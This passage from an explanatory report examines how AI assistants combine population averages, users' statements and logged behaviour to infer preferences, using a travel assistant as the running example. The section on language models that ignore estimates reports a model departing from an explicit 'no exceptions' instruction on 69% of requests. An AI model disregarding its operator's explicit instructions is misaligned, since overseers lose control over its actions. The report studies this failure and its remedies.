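Eckel and Grossman (2008), in *Forecasting Risk Attitudes*, had people choose one of five gambles and then guess what each of the other participants had chosen, and paid them for correct guesses. Women chose more cautiously on average in all three versions of the experiment, and the average guesses reflected this difference. But only 27% of individual guesses were correct, which is only slightly better than the 20% expected from guessing at random.

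*Men, Women and Risk Aversion* (2008), a review by the same researchers, concluded that women were more cautious than men in most studies, but less consistently so when the choice had a realistic context. Filippin and Crosetto (2016) found a sex difference in fewer than 10% of the studies they examined, and a negligible one when they pooled the data. Differences tended to appear when the method offered a safe option and kept the probabilities fixed. Holt and Laury's price list does neither, since both lotteries carry risk and the odds change from row to row.

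Nelson objects to the step from "women in this sample were more cautious on average" to "women are more risk-averse than men", because people tend to hear the second as a claim about every woman. She calculated the size of the difference between the sexes in 24 published articles. Only six contained any difference larger than half a standard deviation, and several contained results in the opposite direction. In most of the studies with suitable data, at least 80% of the women could each be paired with a man who had behaved identically. Two articles had nevertheless concluded that women should always have female financial advisers.

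The setting can also change the result. In an experiment by Carr and Steele that Nelson describes, some participants had to state their sex before playing lotteries that the researchers presented as a test of mathematical ability. The men then took far more risk than the women, by 1.3 to 1.7 standard deviations. When the researchers presented the same lotteries as puzzles and asked about sex afterwards, they found no significant difference. Each comparison involved only about 30 people, so the exact figures are unreliable, but a sign-up form that asks users their sex just before asking about their attitude to risk may distort their answers.

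Falk and colleagues' much larger samples make it hard to deny that women are, on average, more cautious than men. This was true in 95% of the countries, and in most of those the difference was statistically significant. Worldwide, the average difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation (first row of the table). At that size, a randomly chosen woman is more cautious than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be largely right, and a travel assistant gains almost nothing from knowing its user's sex.

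### Other people's experience

Averages are more useful when the uncertainty is about the option rather than the person. Someone who has never stayed at a hotel may learn more from earlier guests than from imagining the stay.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether knowing about another person's experience helps people predict their own feelings. Bownds (2009) quotes a description of them in the blog post *The surprising power of neighborly advice*. In the first, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some had seen the man's profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman from their social network had enjoyed meeting him. The second group's predictions were more accurate. In the other experiment, students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them, and again did better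 when they knew only how someone else had felt after being evaluated. According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*, using other people's experience makes an accurate prediction 30% to 60% more likely.

Gilbert and colleagues call this *surrogation*. It avoids the mistakes people make when they imagine an event, but it introduces another error because people differ. It works better than imagination only when that error is smaller than the mistakes it avoids. In the airport example, the wishes of two randomly chosen travellers typically differ by $30\sqrt{2}$, or about 42 minutes, so an assistant that copied one traveller's wishes for another would typically be wrong by that much. Averaging ten travellers would reduce the error to 31.5 minutes. A user who knows her own wishes to within 20 minutes is better off relying on her own estimate. For a broken shower or a noisy room, which nearly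 everyone dislikes, one earlier guest's report may be enough.

The experiments were small, with 25 students in the first and 88 in the second. According to Walsh and Ayton (2009), the method also denied people the information they would need to imagine the event. A real user can look at the photographs and read the reviews, and these experiments don't show how she should combine the two.

The participants expected the profile or the evaluation to be the better guide, and they still thought so after it had led them to predict poorly. A user may therefore reject a suggestion based on other people's experience even when that experience would predict her enjoyment better than she can. An assistant that relies on such evidence should at least tell her, because she may know of some way she differs from the other guests.

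### Language models as a source of averages

A developer who launches a new service has no data on how its users choose. Language models can substitute for that data because they have learned from an enormous amount of writing about what people like and buy.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, ask a language model to state a new user's trade-offs in familiar units, such as how many Swiss francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. Their method converts the answers into weights for the noisy-choice formula, which predicts what the user will choose. As the user makes real choices, the method revises the weights.

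They tested the method on seven datasets, with 100 people from each. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly before it was given any of the person's own choices. The uninformed method starts with no information about what people value. The last two columns come from a statistical model trained on data from several hundred or more other people who had faced the same kind of choice. "Details" are facts about the person, such as age and income.

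| Choice | Uninformed | Language model | Language model with details | Other people's choices | Other people's choices with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
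| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

When given personal details, the language model beat the uninformed method by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London data, overstate the model's advantage a little because the uninformed method did worse there than random guessing, which would score 35% and 25% respectively.

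Personal details usually helped little. They improved the model based on other people's choices by less than two points on five of the seven datasets, and they made the language model less accurate on four. The exceptions were the London dataset, where the details included whether a person had a driving licence and a car in the household, and the beer dataset, where they included the type of beer the person usually bought. An assistant can probably learn more from what people can do or already do than from their age or sex.

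Arcanjo and colleagues also estimated how many people a developer would have to survey to match the language model. Measured by a score that penalises confident mistakes, the developer would need between about 6 and 40 people, depending on the dataset. Measured by accuracy alone, the number was at most about 6, except for beer, where it was about 65. A language model is therefore useful for the first few users of a new service, after which even a small survey is usually better. The model was also far too overconfident. In a test on the Swiss data, Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen the ranges around its estimates about sixteenfold before the system could learn from a user's choices at a reasonable speed.

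The seven datasets are public and some are more than ten years old, so the language model may have learned from publications about them. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided this problem by questioning OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before publishing any of their human data. They showed the model and about 2,900 Americans pairs of invented life stories that differed in income, length of life, family, career and much else, and asked them which life they would prefer for themselves.

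Two people who read the same pair of stories agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 66% of the time when it answered directly and 68% when it reasoned first. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time. GPT-5.4 therefore predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, but not as well as that person's own earlier choice.

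Abdel Haq and colleagues used these figures to separate real differences in taste from random answers. They estimate that in an average pair, 80% of people truly preferred one story and 20% the other, and that the model identified the majority's favourite 86% to 92% of the time. But even a model that always identified the majority's favourite would agree with a given person only about 69% of the time, because some people prefer the other story and many answer inconsistently. GPT-5.4 is already close to that limit, so knowing the average American better would hardly improve its predictions about individuals.

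Giving the model information about the person didn't meaningfully help either. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each person's age, sex, marital status and number of children and, in one version, their answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, money, risk and similar subjects. They don't claim that a language model can reveal a specific individual's preferences.

### Digital twins

Some researchers have tried to get beyond averages by building "digital twins", language models that use one person's answers to many questions to predict that person's answers to new ones. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides a dataset for this, with answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions. In its first tests, the twins were 71.7% accurate, which was 87.7% of the accuracy achieved by using people's earlier answers to predict their later ones. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that such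 comparisons are made because nobody should expect a twin to predict people perfectly if they contradict themselves two weeks later.

A twin can score well, however, with little information about the person it models. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins that had a person's full set of answers with twins that had only demographic information. The twins with full answers scored 0.748 and those with only demographics scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Random answers scored 0.629.

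The scoring method is part of the problem, because it favours predictions near the middle of the scale. It measures how close a prediction comes to the real answer on a scale from 0 to 1. If people's answers were spread evenly along that scale, a model that predicted 0.5 for everyone would score 0.75 without distinguishing between them at all.

Correlation is a stricter test, since a model that gives everyone the same answer can't achieve a positive correlation. The full set of answers did improve the correlation, so the twins' answers reflected something about the individual. But the correlation was still modest, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about models that predict personality scores from people's writing. Most models' scores stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default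 predictions. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

A developer could check for this by swapping the twins. If Anna's twin predicts Ben's answers as well as Ben's own twin does, neither twin is much use as a model of one person.

### Stereotyping and who bears the errors

Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Lawrence Blum's objection that stereotyping fails to treat people as individuals. If an assistant is more cautious with a user because she is a woman, she can complain even if the statistic behind that caution is correct, because nothing she has said or done supports it.

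An assistant has to start from some estimate, and without a benchmark it may fall back on the language model's own attitudes. This answers the objection that any average, including the one for all travellers, is a fact about other people, but it doesn't justify a separate default for women. The assistant could use the average for all travellers instead, which would increase the typical error by 0.1 minutes.

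A separate default can also be worse for many members of a group, even if it is better on average. If women wanted to arrive earlier than men by a fifth of a standard deviation, the assistant would move their default from 120 minutes to 123. That would bring the default closer to what 52% of women want (those who want more than 121.5 minutes) and further from what the other 48% want.

When an assistant has to pick from a few ready-made options, it can turn a small average difference between groups into a very large difference in treatment. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for model portfolios between 1970 and 2014. An investment of $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio and $676,000 in the moderate one, though the moderate one would also have had a much larger maximum loss, 32% instead of 14%. An assistant choosing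 between these portfolios might give women the conservative one and men the moderate one. Many of the women would have kept theirs simply because it was the default and ended up with much less money, so the cautious choice is not always safer.

Ignoring groups can be unfair too. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite Holm's argument that any imperfect estimate of people's attitudes will give some people an advantage over others. Suppose 10% of travellers need wheelchair assistance and want 180 minutes at the airport, while everyone else wants about 113. The overall average is again 120, so a default of 120 minutes is about 7 minutes too long for most people and an hour too short for those who need assistance. Treating everyone the same would put nearly all the harm on the smaller group.

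The two cases differ because needing assistance directly affects how much time a person needs at the airport, while sex is at best a weak clue to how much she needs. A user can also tell the assistant that she needs help, and will usually want it to take this into account. If the assistant asks a new user about herself, it should ask whether she needs assistance or has bags to check. It doesn't need to ask her sex.

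## How can the three sources be combined?

The traveller's assistant has to choose one departure time using three estimates of how early she wants to be at the airport: the 120-minute average across all travellers, her own answer of "two hours", and the 86-minute mean of her five logged trips. A plain average of the three, 109 minutes, would give one vague answer as much weight as five recorded trips.

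### Weighting by precision

The usual solution is to weight each estimate by its *precision*, which is one divided by the variance of its error (the variance is the standard deviation squared). If the estimates $x_i$ have independent errors with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the combined estimate and its typical error are

$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}}$$

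If the estimates are unbiased and their errors are uncorrelated, weighting each one by the inverse of its variance gives the weighted average with the smallest typical error. For two estimates with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and weights $w$ and $1-w$, the variance of the average is $w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2$, which is smallest when $w/(1-w) = \sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2$. An estimate with twice the standard deviation of the other should therefore get a quarter of the other's weight.

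The benchmark has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, because that is how much travellers differ. Suppose that the traveller's own answer is typically off by 30 minutes too, and so is a single logged trip. If an estimate with that much error has a weight of 1, the benchmark gets 1, her answer gets 1 and the five trips get 5:

$$\frac{1 \times 120 + 1 \times 120 + 5 \times 86}{7} \approx 96 \text{ minutes}$$

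The typical error is $30/\sqrt{7}$, or about 11 minutes, compared with 15 for the plain average. The method also shifts weight gradually from the population to the individual as evidence about her accumulates. The benchmark has all the weight before she has said or done anything, a third after her answer and one trip, and a seventh after her answer and five trips.

The assistant can calculate how much travellers differ and how much her trips vary, but it has to guess the error in her answer because it has no record of what she truly wants. The guess makes little difference here. If her answer were typically off by an hour, its weight would fall to a quarter and the estimate would be 93 minutes instead of 96.

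### Errors that estimates share

The weight of 5 assumes that each trip is fresh evidence of what she wants. But all five could be off in the same direction, for instance if she always underestimates the security queue. Suppose this shared error has a standard deviation of 30 minutes. Averaging five trips reduces the random error but leaves the shared error as it was, so the variance of their mean is

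$$30^2 + \frac{30^2}{5} = 1{,}080$$

The logs then have a weight of 900/1,080, or about 0.83, and the estimate rises to 110 minutes. If the phone logged a thousand trips, the random part would almost vanish, but the shared part would keep the weight below 1. The logs could therefore never have more than a third of the total weight.

This is an example of a general result. As Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If $n$ equally precise estimates have errors that all correlate at $\rho$, they are worth

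$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. Here half the variance of each trip's error is shared, so $\rho$ is 0.5. Five trips are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of trips is worth more than two.

The assistant should reduce a source's weight if it doesn't know which way the error goes, and correct the error if it does. For example, no earlier train was available on two of the five trips. Without those two, the logs average 107 minutes and have a weight of 3, and the combined estimate is 112 minutes.

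Different sources can share errors too. If the traveller's "two hours" only repeats the advice everybody hears, using it alongside the benchmark counts that advice twice. The table shows what happens if the assistant drops her answer.

| Assumption | Weights (benchmark, answer, logs) | Estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors are independent | 1, 1, 5 | 96 | 11 |
| The trips share an error | 1, 1, 0.83 | 110 | 18 |
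| Her answer repeats the benchmark | 1, 0, 5 | 92 | 12 |
| Both | 1, 0, 0.83 | 105 | 22 |

Double counting changes the estimate by only four or five minutes, but it also makes the assistant too confident. In the last row, an assistant that counted her answer anyway would estimate its typical error at 18 minutes when it was actually 23.

Her answer probably contains some information of its own. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses cases like this, where experts' opinions depend on each other because they share some information. By the formula above, if the errors in her answer and the benchmark correlated at 0.5, the two would be worth 1.33 independent estimates, and the last estimate in the table would be 107 instead of 105. The assistant could get more independent evidence by asking a question with no official answer, such as which of two trains she would take.

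### Stated and actual choices in one model

Transport planners have faced the same problem. Railways know from ticket sales how many people travel between two cities, but not who they are or why they go. Onboard surveys provide those details but contain large errors. In the late 1980s, Ben-Akiva and Morikawa developed methods that combined the two sources to correct the surveys' biases and reduce their random error.

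Planners also need to know how travellers would respond to services that don't exist yet. Records of actual trips can't show this, and if the faster option always costs more, they make it hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of price. A survey can offer imaginary services and vary time and price independently, but people may not do what they say. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, estimated both kinds of choice together. In simplified form, the value of an option is

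$$V_{\text{actual}} = bx + aw \qquad \text{and} \qquad V_{\text{stated}} = bx + cz$$

Here $x$ stands for features that matter in both settings, such as time and cost, and $b$ for how much people care about them. The term $aw$ covers influences specific to actual choices, and $cz$ covers the survey's biases and the imaginary services. Because $b$ appears in both equations, both sets of data help estimate it.

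The two kinds of data may contain different amounts of random noise, so the model uses the noisy-choice formula with $\beta$ (how reliably people pick the better option) set to 1 for actual choices and to a *scale factor*, $\mu$, for stated ones. If survey answers are noisier, $\mu$ is below 1. Without the scale factor, people who answered carelessly would appear to care less about everything. To predict what people will do, planners use the equation for actual choices and add the survey's estimate of what a new service is worth.

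Morikawa and colleagues applied the method to a Japanese rail route on which only 4 of 26 daily trains had high-grade carriages. They surveyed 445 rail, bus and car passengers, 255 of whom had a real alternative. Bus and car passengers also ranked the three means of transport in imaginary situations, such as one with 13 high-grade trains a day. The combined model predicted that this change would increase rail trips by 5%, or about 289,000 a year, a forecast that actual choices alone couldn't have produced.

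The results also show a weakness of the method, which assumes that people make the same trade-offs in surveys as in actual choices. Actual choices implied that business travellers valued an hour at about 1,500 yen, while stated choices implied 400 and the combined figure was 560. The scale factor can't reconcile these figures, because the value of time is a ratio of two coefficients and the scale cancels out. The scale factor was 1.33, not significantly different from 1, so the survey answers seem to have been no noisier than the actual choices. A likelihood-ratio test on the published results rejects the assumption of equal trade-offs, with a p-value of about 0.003.

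That doesn't prove that people misreport their trade-offs. The stated choices came only from bus and car passengers, who may care less about speed than rail passengers do, and the estimates of the value of time were imprecise. The test also treats several answers from one passenger as independent, which exaggerates the evidence. *Combining RP and SP data* criticises a popular way of estimating such models for the same mistake. An assistant would make it too if it asked a user ten similar questions and counted the answers as ten independent pieces of evidence.

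Researchers still use joint estimation. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) assumes that survey answers and actual trips reflect the same tastes, with different amounts of noise. It uses survey scenarios to include electric scooters and shared electric bikes, which are missing from its records of actual trips.

*Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that sorts people into types by what they say they would choose, and doesn't need their stated and actual choices to agree. Suppose one job-seeker reports a 90% chance of accepting a job whatever the wage, while another reports 90% for a high wage and 10% for a low one. Both may overstate their willingness to work, but the wage clearly matters more to the second. Researchers can then compare the actual choices of people who gave the same answers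 but faced different circumstances.

Méango and colleagues applied this to Americans under 65, who had estimated their chances of working in two years if their health was good and if it was poor. The answers implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Actual choices implied a smaller effect, and the combined estimate was close to that. If the answers captured the relevant differences between people, the gap came mostly from people misjudging what they would do.

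A travel service could use the same idea by asking new users about a few imaginary trips, then predicting their bookings from those of earlier users who gave similar answers. If everybody overstated their caution to the same degree, the predictions would be no less accurate.

### Starting from a coarse profile

Clatterbuck and colleagues propose using the sources in stages. The assistant first asks a single question: how willing is the user to take risks, from 0 to 10? It then assigns one of five ready-made profiles, which they illustrate with arrival times for international flights:

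| Answer | Profile | Arrival before departure |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Extremely cautious | 6 hours |
| 2–3 | Cautious | 4 hours |
| 4–6 | Average | 3 hours |
| 7–8 | Bold | 2 hours |
| 9–10 | Extremely bold | 1 hour |

After that, the assistant adjusts to the user's behaviour and her answers to short questions, such as whether a layover was too long. Each adjustment applies to only one area of life, so if she regularly books tight connections, the assistant takes more risks with her travel but not with her savings. If her behaviour is very different from what her earlier answer suggested, the assistant can switch her to another profile.

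Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer coarse categories because people judge probabilities poorly and a finely tuned model could fit chance patterns in the data. But with coarse categories, a small difference in an answer can produce a large difference in the result. A user who answers 6 gets three hours at the airport and one who answers 7 gets two, although the same person might easily give either answer on different days. An assistant could avoid this by treating the profile as a starting estimate and combining it with the other evidence.

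The answer to the general question should get only modest weight. Self-ratings for different areas of life correlate at about 0.5. If the general rating correlated as strongly with how early people want to arrive, it would reduce the typical error for a new user from 30 minutes to 26. It would then add a third as much precision as the benchmark provides, so a few trips would outweigh it.

The same correlation suggests that a strict barrier between areas of life wastes some information. The barrier still seems sensible where mistakes have serious consequences. Moving a user's savings into riskier investments because she likes short layovers could do far more harm than taking longer to learn her attitude to investment. Clatterbuck and colleagues haven't tested the staged method, and they suggest new techniques drawing on all three sources might do better.

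### Learning from earlier users

A population benchmark can include how people's preferences vary as well as their average. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) built a system that learns this variation while tutoring a series of students, who each ask 24 questions. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, such as a rigorous proof or a worked example, and the student chooses between the two answers. After each session, the system updates its estimate of how students differ. It uses this to form an initial estimate of the next student's preferences, which it revises after every choice.

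Puech and colleagues simulated the students with an AI model, so they could calculate how much worse the displayed answers were than each student's two favourites. In three groups of 350 students, the system reduced this gap by 44% to 48% compared with picking styles at random. A version that learned about each student from scratch reduced it by 27% to 30%. Rules fitted to each student in hindsight reduced it by 81% to 85%, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

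Learning from other people can also make an assistant worse. In one of the groups, two existing methods that start from the population's average preferences avoided only 23% of the loss, compared with 30% for learning from scratch. Puech and colleagues suggest that the average pulled students towards something that didn't suit them. When they made their own system assume that students hardly differed, the remaining loss rose by 9% to 30%. Precision weighting explains why, since assuming smaller differences between people gives the average more weight. If the travel assistant assumed that travellers differed by 10 minutes instead of 30, the benchmark would get a weight of 9 instead of 1, and the first estimate would be 109 minutes instead of 96.

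To limit this danger, the system uses what it learned from other students only while doing so predicts choices better than learning from scratch. Puech and colleagues tested this safeguard in a simulated population whose members had nothing in common. Without the safeguard, the loss was 13% higher than for learning from scratch, and with it there was no clear difference. A travel assistant could likewise check whether the benchmark improves its predictions before relying on it.

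Simulated students may be more predictable than real ones. Two of the researchers judged which answer the students described in the profiles would prefer. The AI model's choices matched each researcher's about 74% of the time, and the researchers' choices matched each other's 70% of the time. Because real students don't come with profiles, this result is reassuring only about the model's ability to interpret profiles.

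### Language models that ignore the estimate

An assistant can have a good estimate of what its user wants and still not act on it. In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) simulated 50 users making 500 requests each. For each request, an agent had to choose one of six suitable tools, such as flight-search services. Most requests didn't name a tool, so the agent had to learn the user's preference from experience. A small statistical program estimated these preferences and passed the estimates to a language model, which chose the tool.

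The language model often didn't follow the estimates. Gan and colleagues presented them in four ways, including as percentages and in words. Depending on the wording, the model departed from the top-ranked tool on 61% to 87% of the requests that named no tool. It was about three times as accurate when it followed the estimate (41% to 46% correct) as when it didn't (12% to 17%). Even when instructed to pick the tool with the highest percentage, with "no exceptions", it departed from that tool on 69% of requests. This instruction also made the model worse at detecting when a user had asked for a particular tool.

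Splitting the work was more successful. The statistical program made the choice, and the language model only checked whether the user had named a tool. The agent chose correctly on 46% of test requests, compared with 31% for the best of the four wordings. Even a perfect estimate would often have been wrong, because the simulated users varied their choices at random. These figures come from a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B, but the split version also did better with GPT-5.2.

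The advantage disappears when the request makes clear what the user needs. When every request described the right tool in detail without naming it, a language model with no information about the user chose correctly 93% of the time, compared with 63% for the split version. An assistant should therefore use its statistics to fill in what a request leaves out, not to override what the user has just said.

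### When to ask and when to assume

An assistant can also ask another question, but this takes the user's time, and the answer helps less as the assistant learns more. For a new traveller, an answer that is typically off by 30 minutes would reduce the assistant's error from 30 minutes to 21. Once the assistant has data from five trips with a shared error, the same answer would reduce its error only from 22 minutes to 18.

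Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model the choice between asking and assuming. Suppose a user asks for a city itinerary that involves ten yes-or-no decisions. Of the city's visitors, 90% lean towards museums and 10% towards cafés, but on each decision a visitor has a 10% chance of wanting the opposite of what is usual in their group. The assistant knows these figures but doesn't know which group the user belongs to. It can ask about some of the decisions and has to guess the rest. The user's utility is

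$$U = n - k - B$$

where $n$ is the number of decisions, $k$ the number of questions and $B$ the number of wrong guesses. A question therefore costs the user as much as a wrong guess does. In this example, the average results are as follows.

| Visitors | No questions | One question |
|---|---|---|
| Museum lovers (90%) | 9.0 | 7.4 |
| Café lovers (10%) | 1.0 | 7.4 |
| All | 8.2 | 7.4 |

An assistant that maximises average utility won't ask users what they prefer, because nine in ten would gain nothing from answering. It will plan a museum trip for everybody, and only one decision in ten will be right for the café lovers. This saves most users a little effort, but those with unusual preferences have to notice and correct the problem themselves if they want a better plan. This happens even though the assistant has perfect information about the population and no bias against café lovers.

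If the two groups were the same size, asking one question would raise average utility from 5.0 to 7.4. But if visitors also had a 40% chance of departing from their group's usual choice, the question would lower average utility to 4.7, because one answer would reveal little about the other nine. A question is most useful when people's preferences are correlated and the assistant doesn't already have a strong expectation of what they are.

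The best number of questions also depends on how much the designer cares about inequality. Park and colleagues tested this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The system had to guess each person's two favourite kinds, and each question reduced utility by 0.3 times the value of a correct guess. Four questions gave the highest average utility. With a strong aversion to inequality, the best number was nine, and with an even stronger aversion it was all ten. But more concern for equality doesn't always mean more questions. In the original model, a question reduces utility as much as a wrong guess does, so asking about everything leaves nobody with any benefit, and a designer with an extreme aversion to inequality would ask nothing.

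The model assumes that a question is equally burdensome for every user and that wrong guesses are equally bad for every decision. Neither is true for a travel assistant, which should be more willing to ask before buying a nonrefundable ticket than before choosing a seat. It can also state an assumption and make it easy to change ("I've planned mostly museums. Would you prefer cafés?"), so that a user who likes museums only has to glance at the question.

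Current models seem to differ in how many questions they ask users. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), given the same type of prompt, Mistral-Small-24B asked an average of six questions, Qwen3.5-27B asked four and Gemma-4-26B asked two. Most of the questions were about whether a plan fitted the person's goals, and few asked what those goals were.

### Defaults that seem to confirm themselves

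An assistant can mistake the effects of its own assumptions for evidence of what a user wants. Suppose that the traveller prefers to arrive 95 minutes before departure, but accepts any suggestion within half an hour of that because changing it is a nuisance. A new assistant starts from the benchmark and suggests 120 minutes. She accepts, and her phone logs her arrival at that time. The assistant treats this as evidence that she prefers 120 minutes and suggests it again. After 20 trips, precision weighting gives an estimate of 120 minutes with a typical error of $30/\sqrt{21}$, or about 6.5 minutes. The estimate is still 25 minutes too high, even though its calculated error has shrunk with every trip.

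The loop can also affect the other sources. If someone asks the traveller how early she usually arrives, she will now truthfully say "two hours". If many people use the same assistant, their arrivals will cluster around its default. Suppose half of all travellers now arrive exactly 120 minutes early while the rest vary as before. The standard deviation falls from 30 minutes to 21, which doubles the benchmark's weight, although nobody's wishes have changed. The benchmark, her answer and her logs would then all give 120 minutes, but only because the assistant suggested it.

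More data of the same kind can't reveal the mistake, because the assistant never sees what she does when it suggests something else. It has to vary its suggestions occasionally, and it should do so at random. For example, it could show her two trains, one arriving 90 minutes before the flight and the other 120, and preselect one at random. Suppose she takes the later train on nine of the ten trips when it is preselected and on seven of the ten when it isn't. Preselection then makes a difference of 20 percentage points, but she takes the later train 80% of the time overall, so she probably prefers it. If she instead always took whichever train was preselected, her choices would show no preference between them, but an assistant that always preselected the earlier train would have recorded 20 choices in favour of that train.

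At one flight a month, 20 trips take nearly two years. A company could learn faster by randomising across all its users to measure how strongly preselection affects people in general, then giving accepted suggestions less weight in everybody's records. It should also test only options that would be reasonable for the user, because what it learns wouldn't justify making her miss a flight.

Gan and colleagues' simulation shows how trying alternatives helps when an old habit no longer applies. Halfway through, they replaced all the users' preferences with new ones. A version of their agent that always chose the tool with the best record fell from 42% to 30% accuracy, because it kept relying on out-of-date successes. The version that also tried tools it was unsure about fell only from 46% to 42%. The simulation doesn't test defaults that create behaviour, because what the agent offered had no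 effect on what users wanted. The remedy for such defaults is similar, but the benefits aren't always large. When Puech and colleagues had their system select some pairs of answers based on what it could learn from them, the loss fell by only 0.5%, which could easily be due to chance.

Even without experiments, an assistant can record its suggestion for each trip and give more weight to the trips where the traveller changed the suggestion.

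## Which source should prevail when they disagree?

Suppose a man asks his assistant to help him read less social media, then opens the app about once an hour over the next week. The assistant should work out what kind of conflict this is before deciding whether to act on his words or his behaviour.

Sometimes two sources measure the same thing and at least one is wrong. If a man says he opens an app three times a day and his phone logs 16 openings, he may have forgotten most of them, or the phone may have counted background refreshes. More accurate data would resolve the disagreement.

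In other cases both sources can be right because they measure different things. The man may sincerely want to read less and still open the app every hour. Somebody has to decide whether his assistant should act on the wish or the habit, because even a perfect log couldn't show which.

The sources may also only seem to disagree. If he used to spend half an hour on each of three daily visits and now makes 16 visits of a minute each, he is already reading far less. Or he may be opening the app to answer messages from his sister.

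### Should choices win?

The main moral argument for following people's choices is that it protects them from paternalism. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's influential definition of paternalism as interfering with people's autonomy without their consent because one believes it will benefit them. Worries about paternalism are also a major reason many welfare economists judge what is good for people by the preferences their behaviour implies.

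This argument is strong against an assistant that hides the app because its developer disapproves of social media, but much weaker here, because the man asked for help. An assistant that ignored his request and kept sending him notifications would also be overruling him.

A more practical argument for relying on behaviour is that it usually produces better recommendations. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) cites Xavier Amatriain, who concluded from his experience at Netflix and elsewhere that behavioural signals are "almost always" better than explicit ratings. But companies usually judge recommendations by whether people respond to them, which is itself behaviour. Neil Hunt of Netflix pointed out in a 2014 talk that the company's key measure, whether users watched films, couldn't distinguish between people who got value from the service and people addicted to it.

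### Listening to users

Ekstrand and Willemsen want developers to listen to what users say as well as watch what they do. They see two possible explanations when someone says one thing and does another. The person may not understand their own desires, in which case recommendations based on behaviour will work well. Or the person may be unhappy with their behaviour and want to change it, and such recommendations will then reinforce it.

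The man would open the app every hour under either explanation, so his log can't show which is right. He may also have meant what he said on Sunday and changed his mind by Wednesday, or he may have said it only because it sounded responsible.

His request still shows how he would like the future to differ, which a record of his past behaviour doesn't. The record can help the assistant choose a realistic next step. Ekstrand and Willemsen describe a system that ranks ways to save energy by difficulty, so that it can recommend ones a person is likely to manage. Turning off the lights when leaving a room, for example, is easier than buying an efficient washing machine. The assistant could similarly begin by turning off the app's notifications, and suggest deleting the app only if that isn't enough.

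When someone asks for help with a habit, it seems best to use their statement to set the goal and their behaviour to choose the method. That doesn't mean statements should always prevail. If the man had only ticked "less social media" in a list of 20 New Year's resolutions, six months of hourly use would be a good reason to doubt that he meant it. Acting on a statement too literally can also backfire. Blocking the app would reduce his reading, but it might cut him off from his sister.

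### Who decides what someone would want on reflection?

A third option is to do what the man would want after informed reflection. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss a similar idea, which they call deep preferences. They think following these might be ideal, but set the option aside because deep preferences are the hardest kind to elicit. Where deep preferences differ from what people say and do, developers would have to impose standards they hadn't learned from users.

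Adapting a model to an individual doesn't solve this problem. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalizing the Alignment of Large Language Models to Individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) do not claim that a personalised model will do what its user would endorse on reflection, particularly if it learns from implicit signals such as conversational cues.

Reflection may not produce a single answer. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe an investor who is cautious both about each investment and about how much money she will have in retirement. If she always picks the safe investment, she will very probably end up with much less. With better information she would see this, but she would still have to decide how much worry to accept now for more money later.

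People may also want different things from a single decision than from a long series of them. Many would refuse a coin toss that could win them $1,000 or lose them $750, but be more willing to accept 100 such tosses, which would gain $12,500 on average and have only about a 7% chance of losing money overall. An assistant that makes many small decisions for someone could show her what a cautious policy and a bold one would add up to, and let her choose.

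That suggests the user should decide. An assistant can predict what its user would want on reflection, but it should offer the prediction as a suggestion the user can accept or reject. Clatterbuck and colleagues allow for possible exceptions in extreme cases, where the need to interfere is obvious and there is no time to ask.

### Old goals and new ones

People's goals also change. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) discusses the difficulty this creates for personalised AI advisers and calls it the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" by holding on to the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adjusting to whatever the user now values or aspires to.

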